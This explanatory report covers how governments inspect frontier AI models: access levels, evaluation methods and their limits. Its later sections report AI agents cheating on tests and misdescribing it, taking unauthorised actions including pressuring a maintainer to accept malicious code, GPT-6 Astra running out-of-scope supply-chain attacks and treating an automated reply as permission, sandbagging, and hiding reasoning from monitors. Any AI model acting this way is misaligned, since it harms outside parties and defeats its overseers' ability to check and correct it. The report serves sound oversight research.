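# Government inspection of frontier AI models: access for scientific understanding, how it could work, and what it can show

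## What it means for a government to inspect a model

When a government inspects frontier AI models, scientists it employs or appoints examine the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and how their developers made them. These models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They write text and software, and increasingly they carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A scientist inspecting one would first ask what the system is, how it came to behave as it does, and how to tell whether the answers are right.

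A government that wants to understand a large language model (LLM), the type of AI in question, would naturally start by asking its developer. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons not to stop there. A developer may misstate what it knows, as tobacco companies did about their products for some fifty years. It may also not know, because a model could do more things than one company can test for, and its inner workings are hard to understand even for the people who built it. The second reason holds even if every company is honest, and it is the reason to involve scientists.

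The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper of its testing body, argued that governments need to understand AI better before they can make effective policy on it, and that only governments can run tests that depend on very sensitive national-security knowledge. Poor understanding has already left gaps in draft law. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act left out general-purpose models of this kind altogether.

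### Origins and the bodies involved

The practice dates fairly precisely to 12 June 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in his *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". The access was meant to help the government build better tests and understand the systems' opportunities and risks, and it was accompanied by £100 million for an expert taskforce. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear exactly what the companies had pledged to share. The phrase "research and safety" also combined two purposes that can diverge, and much of the confusion about inspection stems from that pairing.

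The British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and, in February 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), succeeded the US AI Safety Institute and is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of models that may pose national-security risks. In the autumn of 2026 it took the name in the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but its earlier agreements and assessments use the old one. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, takes part in classified testing. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy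 director told a conference the agency wants access to "all the models". The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and, unlike AISI and CAISI, has legal powers to demand access.

### What there is to inspect

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does with any input. Anyone who has the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand, and the file contains no readable rules such as "refuse to help with poisons". An account of the model should therefore include how it was trained.

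Training begins with pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing and computer code. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards is called post-training. Some of this is further training on written examples of good answers. Some of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring rule (the reward) rates the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. A reward for making a program pass its tests also reinforces passing them by a trick, so the reward is one of the first things a scientist would want to read.

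During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint records the model at one moment, so a scientist can use a series of them to find when a behaviour appeared and check what the training contained at that time.

Besides the weights, a deployed system includes written instructions that developers place in front of every conversation, telling the model what role to play and what to decline. Developers also add safeguards. Some are trained into the weights as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and others are separate programs that screen questions and answers. Developers connect tools, such as web search or the ability to run code, which can let the model act as well as give advice. They also monitor use with logs and alarms meant to catch abuse. A model version is a particular checkpoint together with the instructions and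 safeguards it runs with.

Versions of the same model can behave differently. Suppose a developer sells an assistant under one name to the public and to approved security firms. Both versions run on the same weights, but only the public version has an instruction not to write code that attacks other software and a filter that blocks such code in its output. If asked to turn a published description of a software flaw into a working attack, the public version refuses and the other writes it. A scientist who tested only the public version would have measured the effect of these safeguards and learned little about the model. If the developer then switches to a newer checkpoint without changing the name, the results for both versions may no longer hold for what customers are using.

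In the United States, NIST (2026) says that companies frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can thoroughly measure national-security capabilities. These versions are suitable for finding out what the weights can do, but not what the public can get the product to do, so a report on either has to name the version tested.

Kolt and colleagues list what developers could report to governments about current and upcoming training runs: the model's architecture, the computing power, how the developer collected and filtered the data, the human feedback, the reward functions and the training techniques. Because this information is commercially sensitive, they would share it only with governments. Rival developers and independent experts would receive only information about risks and how to mitigate them. Kolt and colleagues concede that the line is hard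 to draw. For example, a new technique for making a model follow its developer's intentions is a safety measure, but it also makes the product better. Anderljung and colleagues would also give outside scrutineers working access to the model, its base model and related models in the same family, and let them train the model further.

### Inspection and its neighbours

Inspection for scientific understanding aims to explain what a model can do and what in its development produced those abilities, and to establish how strongly the evidence supports that explanation. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that outside scrutineers "might be better understood as scientists rather than auditors", who advance understanding instead of checking a system against best practice. Their term, external scrutiny, covers audits, tests and research, so the remark describes how scrutineers should approach their work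 more than it separates scientific inspection from other kinds. Governments also need that distinction, because the same few weeks of access to a model can serve quite different purposes.

| Activity | Question | Who acts on the answer | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection for understanding | What can this model do, and what made it so? | Researchers who design tests; officials who write policy | An explanation that others can check and that predicts how further models will behave |
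| Testing before release | Does this version have dangerous abilities or weak safeguards? | The developer; security agencies that must prepare | The testers find serious problems while there is time to fix them |
| Audit of compliance | Did the developer do what a rule or its own promise requires? | A regulator, a board or a customer | A well-founded verdict of compliance or breach |
| Licence decision | May the developer train, release or sell this model? | The licensing authority, whose answer binds the developer | Sound models go ahead, unsafe ones do not, and the reasons survive a challenge |
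| Investigation of an incident | What happened, and what would prevent a repeat? | The developer, the authorities and those whom the incident harmed | A correct account of the causes, and no second incident of the kind |

Testing before release is the practice most similar to inspection for scientific understanding, since testers and researchers use many of the same techniques. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), which is not a regulator, intended its early evaluations to give warning signs, not to certify systems as "safe" or "unsafe". *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* explained that AISI could not test every released model, so it chose those it thought most likely to have harmful capabilities. Choosing models this way is sensible for finding danger but poorly suited to learning why a capability arises. For that, scientists also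 need models that lack the capability, such as smaller models from the same family, earlier checkpoints, or a version trained on different data.

The timetable also differs. A test has to finish before the release date, while Anderljung and colleagues describe useful work that starts long before it, such as predicting a model's abilities from smaller models or from its training data. Still, testing and research help each other. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists advancing the science of evaluation as one reason for independent testing, and research questions often begin with an odd test result.

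An audit checks conduct against a standard written beforehand. This makes audits comparable, but it also limits them to what its writers thought of. Anderljung and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them, and Enron, whose auditors missed a fraud partly because their standards were formulaic. A developer could pass an honest audit even if its model had a new property that a scientist would find alarming. It could also fail an audit over missing paperwork, without anyone learning anything about the model.

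Political arguments tend to confuse inspection with licensing, because opponents of licensing may see any official look at an unreleased model as a first step towards it. The American executive order of June 2026 formally separates the two. It invites developers to give the government limited access before release and states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, a point that the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) stresses. But the order also provides for secret tests of models' hacking abilities, used to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". According to the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency develop the tests, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers.

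Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that only the access is voluntary, while the classification rests on a benchmark that the company can neither see nor contest. He has a point, but the scheme is not a licence, because a company can decline the programme. The secrecy does prevent the scheme from contributing to public science, since researchers outside government cannot check results they cannot read.

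An incident investigation starts from an event. Slides from a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety knowledge, for learning and prevention, from the formal notice sent to a designated authority after a qualifying incident. The British government makes a similar distinction. In October 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest models, and separately announced that the government would develop procedures for incidents involving AI agents (models that act through tools), including how to contain them and support the people affected. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* reports that he cited a case in Australia in which an OpenAI agent had obtained information from a government website without authorisation. An investigator would want to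 know how that agent got in, while a scientist would study what in the training of such models makes them try.

Such explanations have practical uses. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Whether that threshold is right depends on how ability grows with computing power and how much post-training adds. Kolt and colleagues say officials could use better information to revise such thresholds.

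### When research turns up a danger

The distinctions are harder to keep when research uncovers a danger. For example, a government scientist might be studying how a model learned to break into computer systems. She measures the skill at forty checkpoints and finds that it stays near zero until late in reinforcement learning, then climbs steeply, which points to a particular group of training tasks as the probable cause. While confirming the result, she finds that the version on sale runs on the last of these checkpoints, and that slightly rewording a request seems to get past its filter. The law requires her agency to act on a serious danger of this sort, so it is unclear whether she is still doing research.

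Her question hasn't changed since the morning, but other people now have to act on part of the answer. The agency's duty depends on what it knows, so calling the project research does not remove that duty. The project's research purpose does affect the next step, because her measurements describe checkpoints in a laboratory. An order to restrict a product needs evidence about the version on sale, with its filter running, and the developer should have a chance to reply. So she reports the danger and returns to the training tasks, while colleagues with enforcement duties test the product. The scheme of Kolt and colleagues allows for this. Under it, a government that receives worrying information can question the developer, consult specialists and run further evaluations, and different agencies may be the right recipients for different findings.

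What happens to an inspector's warning depends on which body she works for. AISI uses its findings in its dealings with companies, national-security partners and foreign counterparts, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. An inspector there could warn any of them, but AISI can't force them to act or order a recall. The AI Office can evaluate a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that doesn't comply.

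It is not unusual for one agency to do both research and enforcement. The American road-safety agency crashes cars, analyses and publishes the data, and sets national standards. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press article, contrasts this with the way AI testing works. The example is only partly reassuring, because a road-safety agency can buy a car from a dealer and learn most of what it needs by wrecking it, whereas the scientist with the forty checkpoints depends on the developer for every one of them. A company that expects each research visit to lead to an enforcement case has a reason to show less.

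A government could remove that reason by promising that its scientists will keep dangers to themselves, but it could not keep that promise for long and should not make it. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a developer must give up some control over what happens to the results, because if it can stop scrutineers from informing the relevant people, it can stop the information from being useful. Before it receives the first checkpoint, the agency therefore has to decide which findings must leave the research team, who receives them and how fast. A duty to report only serious and present dangers would probably reduce the developer's candour less than a duty to report every breach of a rule, and the developer should know which duty applies when it opens its records.

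## How much of a model outsiders can be shown

The scientist with the forty checkpoints has more access than most outsiders get. A developer can let an inspector only type questions to the model, or it can give her access to the weights, the training records and the results of its own tests. The conclusions she can draw depend heavily on this access, so her findings mean little to a reader who doesn't know what she was given.

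### Four kinds of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes three terms from software testing and adds one of its own.

Black-box access lets an inspector send their own inputs to the system and study the outputs. Anyone who uses a chatbot has it, though an inspector may get it before release and with fewer limits on use.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and converts the scores z into probabilities with the formula p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub>). An inspector with grey-box access may see these probabilities, usually as logarithms, or some of the activations, which are the values the model computes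 internally. How much she sees varies by arrangement.

White-box access is full access to the model. An inspector can see its weights, all its activations and its gradients, which measure how much a result would change if one weight or input value changed slightly. She can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples she chooses.

Outside-the-box access covers information about how a model was developed and deployed. It can include source code, training data, training settings, documentation, deployment details and the findings of the developer's own tests.

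White-box access includes everything in grey-box access, which in turn includes everything in black-box access. Outside-the-box access is separate from all three, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit. An inspector who has the weights may still not know which texts the model was trained on, because the weights file doesn't list them. Another inspector could read every internal memo without ever querying the model.

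Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, de facto white-box access, in which the inspector sends analyses to run on the model but can't copy its weights. Copying the weights is the only white-box operation this rules out in their comparison of techniques, but building an interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem.

Papers draw the borders between these kinds of access differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count it as grey-box unless the inspector can also rewrite the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access, together with helpful-only models, which developers train to comply with requests rather than refuse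 them. Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only models as black-box, since the inspector only queries them. The two papers also disagree about how to classify the chain of thought, the working that some models write out before they answer. Even within *Frontier AI Auditing*, the glossary includes training data in white-box access, but a later table excludes it. An agency that negotiates for "white-box access" should therefore list what that access includes.

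### Access, information and time

A single scale from black-box to white-box access also leaves out how much time the inspector has. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it, and time as separate dimensions. They divide the information into training data, deployment settings, and the developer's internal tests and safeguards, and grade each by depth of disclosure. For training data, the shallowest disclosure lists the topics the developer left out and the dual-use topics (useful for harm as well as good) it kept. A deeper one gives the share of dual-use material in the data, and the deepest lets evaluators run controlled searches of the datasets.

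More of one dimension of access only partly makes up for less of another. Log-probabilities can save time, because they give steadier estimates from fewer samples. But a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find by querying the model, even with access to the whole training set. Detailed documents are also of little use to evaluators who have no time to read them.

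From these dimensions Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, each of which includes the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only versions; chain of thought; filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; direct access to the filters |
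| Training data | Topics and sources excluded; dual-use topics included; subjects of fine-tuning; the document setting out intended behaviour | Nothing | Detailed contents of the datasets and how the developer curated them |
| Deployment | Standing instructions; the model's tools and permissions | Configuration of tools and data access; settings used when the model runs | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
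| Internal tests | The developer's assertions about its results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List of safeguards; design and measured performance of the filters | Nothing | Filter thresholds; data used for safety training; rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

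The levels are meant to specify what counts as "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for. The Code is not legally binding, but developers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as allowing three standards. They match AL1 to "best practice", meaning what developers generally accept, AL2 to "the state of the art", and AL3 to "more innovative" methods that go beyond it. AL1 would suit a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 a release with a significant jump in ability, and AL3 a step-change in ability, where the decision to release depends on the evaluation's result.

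AL2 is arguably the state of the art because companies have already provided most of its parts somewhere. OpenAI, for example, has offered fine-tuning on customers' data and shown log-probabilities. AL2 requires no more disclosure of training data than AL1 because no frontier developer appears to have disclosed more than that. AL3 goes further than any known practice, since outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on a closed model when the paper appeared in January 2026.

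The match is Charnock and colleagues' own interpretation. They concede that the Code allows other readings and that their picture of current practice rests on public information. The match is weakest on time. The Code calls 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, but the recorded periods that evaluators actually get seem quite different.

### What evaluators have received

Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Elsewhere in the paper, they round this to one week and give the same figure for Claude Sonnet 4. A week is about a quarter of the time the Code suggests. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators across the field rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

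In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and try common prompting tricks, which tend to find only obvious problems. With more time, they can write new tests, fix broken ones and repeat runs to see whether a result holds. But a longer evaluation takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. It also has a scientific drawback, because the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime.

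The deepest access to models that Brundage and colleagues knew of went to AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research and METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It consisted of queries, helpful-only versions, some chain of thought, limited internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. Charnock and colleagues describe one such assurance, in which OpenAI told METR that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check this from the statement alone. AISI and CAISI have seen more of the safeguards, including several versions of the filters, their design and their known weaknesses. This is still some progress since January 2024, when Casper and colleagues knew of no outside audit of a leading model that went beyond queries and limited documentation.

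Evaluators also face practical problems that the access levels don't cover. Brundage and colleagues report very low query limits, faults that appear only after hours of testing, and mid-evaluation updates that invalidate earlier results. Some providers switch to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. This last problem is probably the worst for scientific work, since the evaluator may unknowingly average results from two different models.

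### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit. Set out in steps, with an opening standard that the paper leaves partly implicit, the argument runs:

1. A rigorous audit finds rare failures as well as common ones, gives grounds for believing that others are absent, and traces what it finds to a cause.
2. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can try. Testers have to choose by judgement, and they miss failures that ordinary tests don't reach, such as backdoors.
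3. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists. Without further assumptions, it can't show that none does.
4. Outputs alone seldom reveal a cause. The tester can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, and a model's explanation of its own answer tends not to match how it reached the answer.
5. Access to the internals, to fine-tuning and to development records permits methods that narrow each of these gaps.
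6. Black-box access alone is therefore insufficient for a rigorous audit.

The steps about the limits of querying are hard to dispute. The argument depends more on step 5, and the evidence for it is uneven. Gradients make searching for inputs that cause a failure far more efficient, and several of the most effective attacks on closed models began as white-box attacks on open ones. But Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect.

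In their example, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With queries, she can only collect conversations in which it did not. With access to the model's activations, she can train a simple classifier to tell from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model probably can't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics, and this is better evidence than any number of such conversations. But a classifier can also fail because it is too simple, so the strength of the evidence depends on how hard she tried to find one that works.

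Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs at least black-box access to the trained model. They find that the training data, the training procedure and the model's architecture are each insufficient for an audit, because the same data or procedure can produce many models that differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness. Only access to the trained model yields evidence about the system that people will use, and black-box access is the weakest form of such access.

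Cen and Alur also credit black-box testing with several advantages. It reveals little about the developer's trade secrets, and it lets the auditor try situations that have not yet come up. Because it ignores the model's internals, it works on any architecture, so an agency can keep the same test after the developer redesigns the model, or use it to compare rival models. The auditor also observes the system's actual behaviour. Cen and Alur contrast this with an audit of a human hiring committee, whose members could misreport whom they would hire, and write that an AI system is guaranteed to respond in the audit as it would in practice.

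That guarantee is too strong for current models. A developer that knows the test questions can train a model to do well on them, and some models appear to recognise when someone is testing them. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. Cen and Alur leave open the problem of ensuring that evidence from an audit reflects the deployed system. The argument for black-box access as a minimum still holds, because an inspector who never ran the model would know even less about it.

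The two papers agree on a good deal. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not sufficient in every context and can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. Citing Casper and colleagues, they add that deeper access may give auditors more information about how to fix a fault. Casper and colleagues call querying useful and recommend combining it with white-box methods, which find different failures. The papers still disagree about how often an auditor needs more than black-box access. Cen and Alur think that full access to the whole process of making a model is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work on many systems can't be tailored to the details of each.

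Much of that difference comes from the questions each paper addresses. Cen and Alur's main case is a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. The law concerns the rates at which the software selects people from different groups, which an auditor can estimate from outputs. Casper and colleagues have the better argument when a government scientist wants to know what causes a particular model to behave as it does.

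### One question at every level

Suppose an agency asks whether a new model can work out why a virology experiment failed. That skill would help a vaccine laboratory, but also someone trying to make a weapon. When a scientist gives the public product such a problem, it offers only general advice about checking supplies. The model may lack the skill, its training may have taught it to hold back, a filter may be cutting its answers short, or the scientist may have phrased the question badly.

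With the public product alone, she can report that ordinary users don't easily get this help, but she can't tell the explanations apart.

At AL1, she switches off the filters and gives 300 problems to a helpful-only version. If it solves many of them, the model has the skill, and she can establish this without deeper access. She can also run the problems on earlier checkpoints. If one from before the safety training does well, that training probably hid the skill.

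Suppose instead that it solves none. If the true success rate on such problems were p, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is under about 1% for problems and prompts like hers. But the agency wanted to know whether anyone could draw the skill out by any means. That depends on the best result over all possible prompts, and an average over 300 of them puts no limit on it. With this level of access, she can tell the agency on that question only that she found no sign of the skill with these methods.

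The agency can use Cen and Alur's treatment of audits as hypothesis tests to decide what to do with that answer. If the agency presumes that the model lacks the skill unless the evidence shows otherwise, the scientist bears the burden of proof, and the developer gains by showing her little. Presuming that the model has the skill gives the developer a reason to hand over whatever would persuade the scientist otherwise.

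AL2 gives her two stronger methods. She can list four possible faults for each problem and read the probability the model assigns to the right one, whatever it goes on to write. An average well above the 25% expected from guessing would suggest that the model can identify more faults than its written answers show. She can also fine-tune it on a few dozen solved problems and test it on new ones. A large improvement would suggest that anyone able to train the model further could easily get this skill from it, though the examples might have taught the skill rather than drawn it out. Fine-tuning a smaller model from the same family on the same examples would help her tell which happened. If the smaller model barely improves, the larger one probably had most of the skill before she began. If fine-tuning the larger model fails too, her negative answer is much stronger than it was at AL1.

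With AL3's white-box access, she can train a classifier on the activations to see whether the model internally separates one kind of fault from another even when its written answers are vague. She can also use gradients to search for inputs that bring out a specific diagnosis, or write a loss function that penalises evasive answers. Together, these methods could support the conclusion that the model identifies the fault and withholds it. If they all fail, she has the best evidence of absence that current methods offer, but not proof. A model could also represent the right diagnosis without being able to use it, so she needs behavioural evidence as well as a successful classifier.

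Knowing how the model was developed would change how she reads all of these results. If the developer removed virology papers from the training data, a failure to find the skill becomes easier to believe. If the data contain thousands of laboratory troubleshooting records, she should suspect her methods before trusting a negative result. The developer's own test reports might settle the question fastest, since its staff may already have found a prompt that elicits the skill. None of this information would be conclusive without access to the model, because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce models with different abilities.

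How much of this she can do depends on how long she has. In under a week she could run an existing set of problems and perhaps repeat it once. In twenty working days she could write new problems with virologists, correct the bad ones and try fine-tuning. The white-box work would probably take longer. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit of a few weeks to a few months with mainly black-box access costs $300,000 to $600,000. They put one lasting several months with grey-box access at $1 million or more. An agency with a fixed budget may do best to start with a helpful-only model and the developer's test reports, and to pay for the deeper work only if the model doesn't show the skill.

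## Studying how a model behaves

A government scientist can study a model from the outside, by giving it tasks and recording what it does, or from the inside, by measuring and changing the values it computes. The outside methods are cheaper and easier to explain to an official. Finding out what causes a model's behavior usually requires the inside methods, which are newer and less well tested. The table lists seven methods, roughly from the least access to the most.

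| Method | Access it needs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated task tests | Queries | How often the model completes a task under set conditions |
| Tests without safeguards | Filters switched off, or a helpful-only version | What the model can do, or tends to do, when nothing blocks it |
| Reading written reasoning | The raw chain of thought | What the model writes down before it acts |
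| Output probabilities | Log-probabilities | How likely an answer was, even if the model didn't give it |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further | Ability that prompts fail to bring out |
| Probes | Activations | Whether the model's internal state differs between two situations |
| Interventions | The means to change activations during a run | Whether an internal state affects behaviour |

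### Repeated tasks

The most common experiment gives the model a task whose result a program can check. The scientist runs the model many times from the same starting point and counts the successes. One run is not enough, because a model picks each token partly at random and can fail at a task it completed a minute earlier.

AISI's hardest test of this kind is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts with a network connection but no login credentials, and must gain administrative control of the company's research systems. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6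 Sol never succeeded.

However, a misconfigured router in the simulation let the models reach internal services without breaking in, as AISI had intended them to. Repeating the test did not guard against this error, because all 23 successful runs took place on the same faulty network. The runs show what the models can do from a foothold inside the network, but not whether they could have gained that foothold. The network also had no human defenders.

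Limits on time and computing also affect what a test measures. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. A scientist who stopped every run after a day would have scored at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successes as failures, and would have mistaken a difference in speed for a large gap in ability. AISI found the same problem in its own work, where raising the cap on computing changes the measured ability and even the field's apparent rate of progress.

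A model can also appear to succeed by cheating, AISI's term for reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. Every model AISI checked for this tried to cheat. Asking the model about it afterwards is unreliable. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models called their cheating wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented it as permitted. The scientist therefore has to read the record of what the model did, or have software read it, before counting a success.

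### Tests without the safeguards

AISI disabled the models' safeguards for Zero Energy. With them on, a failed run might have meant only that a filter had stepped in.

A developer can remove safeguards in two ways. It can switch off the separate filters and leave the weights unchanged, so that the scientist sees how the customers' model would act without the filters. Or it can supply a helpful-only version, which has different weights because it was trained to comply with requests. That version is well suited to measuring skill but is a poor guide to inclination, since it can't show whether the ordinary model would have refused.

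Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that versions of a model with fewer safeguards could also reveal tendencies towards deception that safety training has suppressed but not removed. This is possible, but the training that makes these versions compliant might itself create such tendencies, so a scientist would want to find at least traces of them in the ordinary version.

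### AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra with its filters switched off before OpenAI released the model in September 2026. The idea for the test came partly from an accident in July, when AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models with a live internet connection. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target relies on. The agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

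Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of event experimentally in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They had a language model write 100 scenarios, each a hacking exercise with a stated boundary and an internet connection seemingly left on by accident. Most runs opened with a summary of failed earlier attempts, so the tested model started when the permitted approaches appeared to have run out. Another model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, simulated the response to every command, and nothing reached a real system. The team ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the cyber classifiers off and the full written reasoning visible. Language models graded the transcripts, and researchers checked the grading.

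According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still stuck on a simulated CAPTCHA, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

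The team asked for scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra attacks strangers in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative than the rate, but it seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which calls Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Both results can be right, because a model could behave better on everyday work and worse on a hard exercise where every permitted approach has failed. An agency that saw only one of the results would be misled.

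Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often misbehaved during early testing and changed only the instructions, adding a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on instructions that let the model interpret the scope generously, though some of it continued despite a plain prohibition.

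In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked the operator for permission in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. The two older models never asked.

An outside researcher with public access could not have obtained these results. Before release, she would have had no model to test. After release, she would have faced OpenAI's classifiers, which are designed to block such activity before it starts, so a low count of attacks would mostly have reflected the classifiers' effect. She could have built the same simulation and recorded whatever got through, but without Astra's raw reasoning she would not have known that it often considered whether a target was in scope and then attacked it anyway.

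### The model's written reasoning

To use a model's written reasoning as evidence, a scientist first collects the raw text from every run. She has a program mark the passages relevant to her question, reads those and a sample of the rest, and compares what the model wrote with what it did. This can show when the model changed its plan, which is often unclear from a list of its actions.

The first danger is that a model's stated reason isn't the real one. Astra sometimes justified an attack by writing that the target was only simulated. In one case it wrote that a file fingerprint was fake because it had 63 characters, but Souly and colleagues counted the correct 64. They suggest that the simulated setting may sometimes have been a justification for the attack rather than its cause.

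A model's written reasoning can also leave things out. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it. The information a model does write down can be hard to find. One of Astra's notes reads, in full, "Maintainer external, real; scheduled manual humans, not lab." Astra's writing style differed so much from that of earlier models that AISI's tools sometimes missed statements about the simulation when analysing whole transcripts.

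OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the problem had grown. It said Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test (sandbagging) without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The news site Forkast reported that success at controlling the reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. It also reported that when testers prompted the model to hide, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of its predecessor's.

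OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide its reasoning, and that it found no sign of secret messages inside innocent-looking text. So the results show that Astra can conceal its reasoning, not that it does so unprompted. Because of that ability, an inspector can now conclude very little from the absence of an incriminating passage. If she does find one, it is still a good lead that she can check against the model's actions.

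### Output probabilities and fine-tuning

Written reasoning depends on what the model happens to write. Log-probabilities also cover the answers it might have given. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given everything before it:

P(answer) = p(t<sub>1</sub>) × p(t<sub>2</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(t<sub>n</sub> | t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>n−1</sub>)

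If an answer has ten tokens and each has a probability of one half, the model will produce it about once in a thousand tries. A scientist limited to ordinary queries might never see it. With log-probabilities, she can calculate that probability from a single pass through the model.

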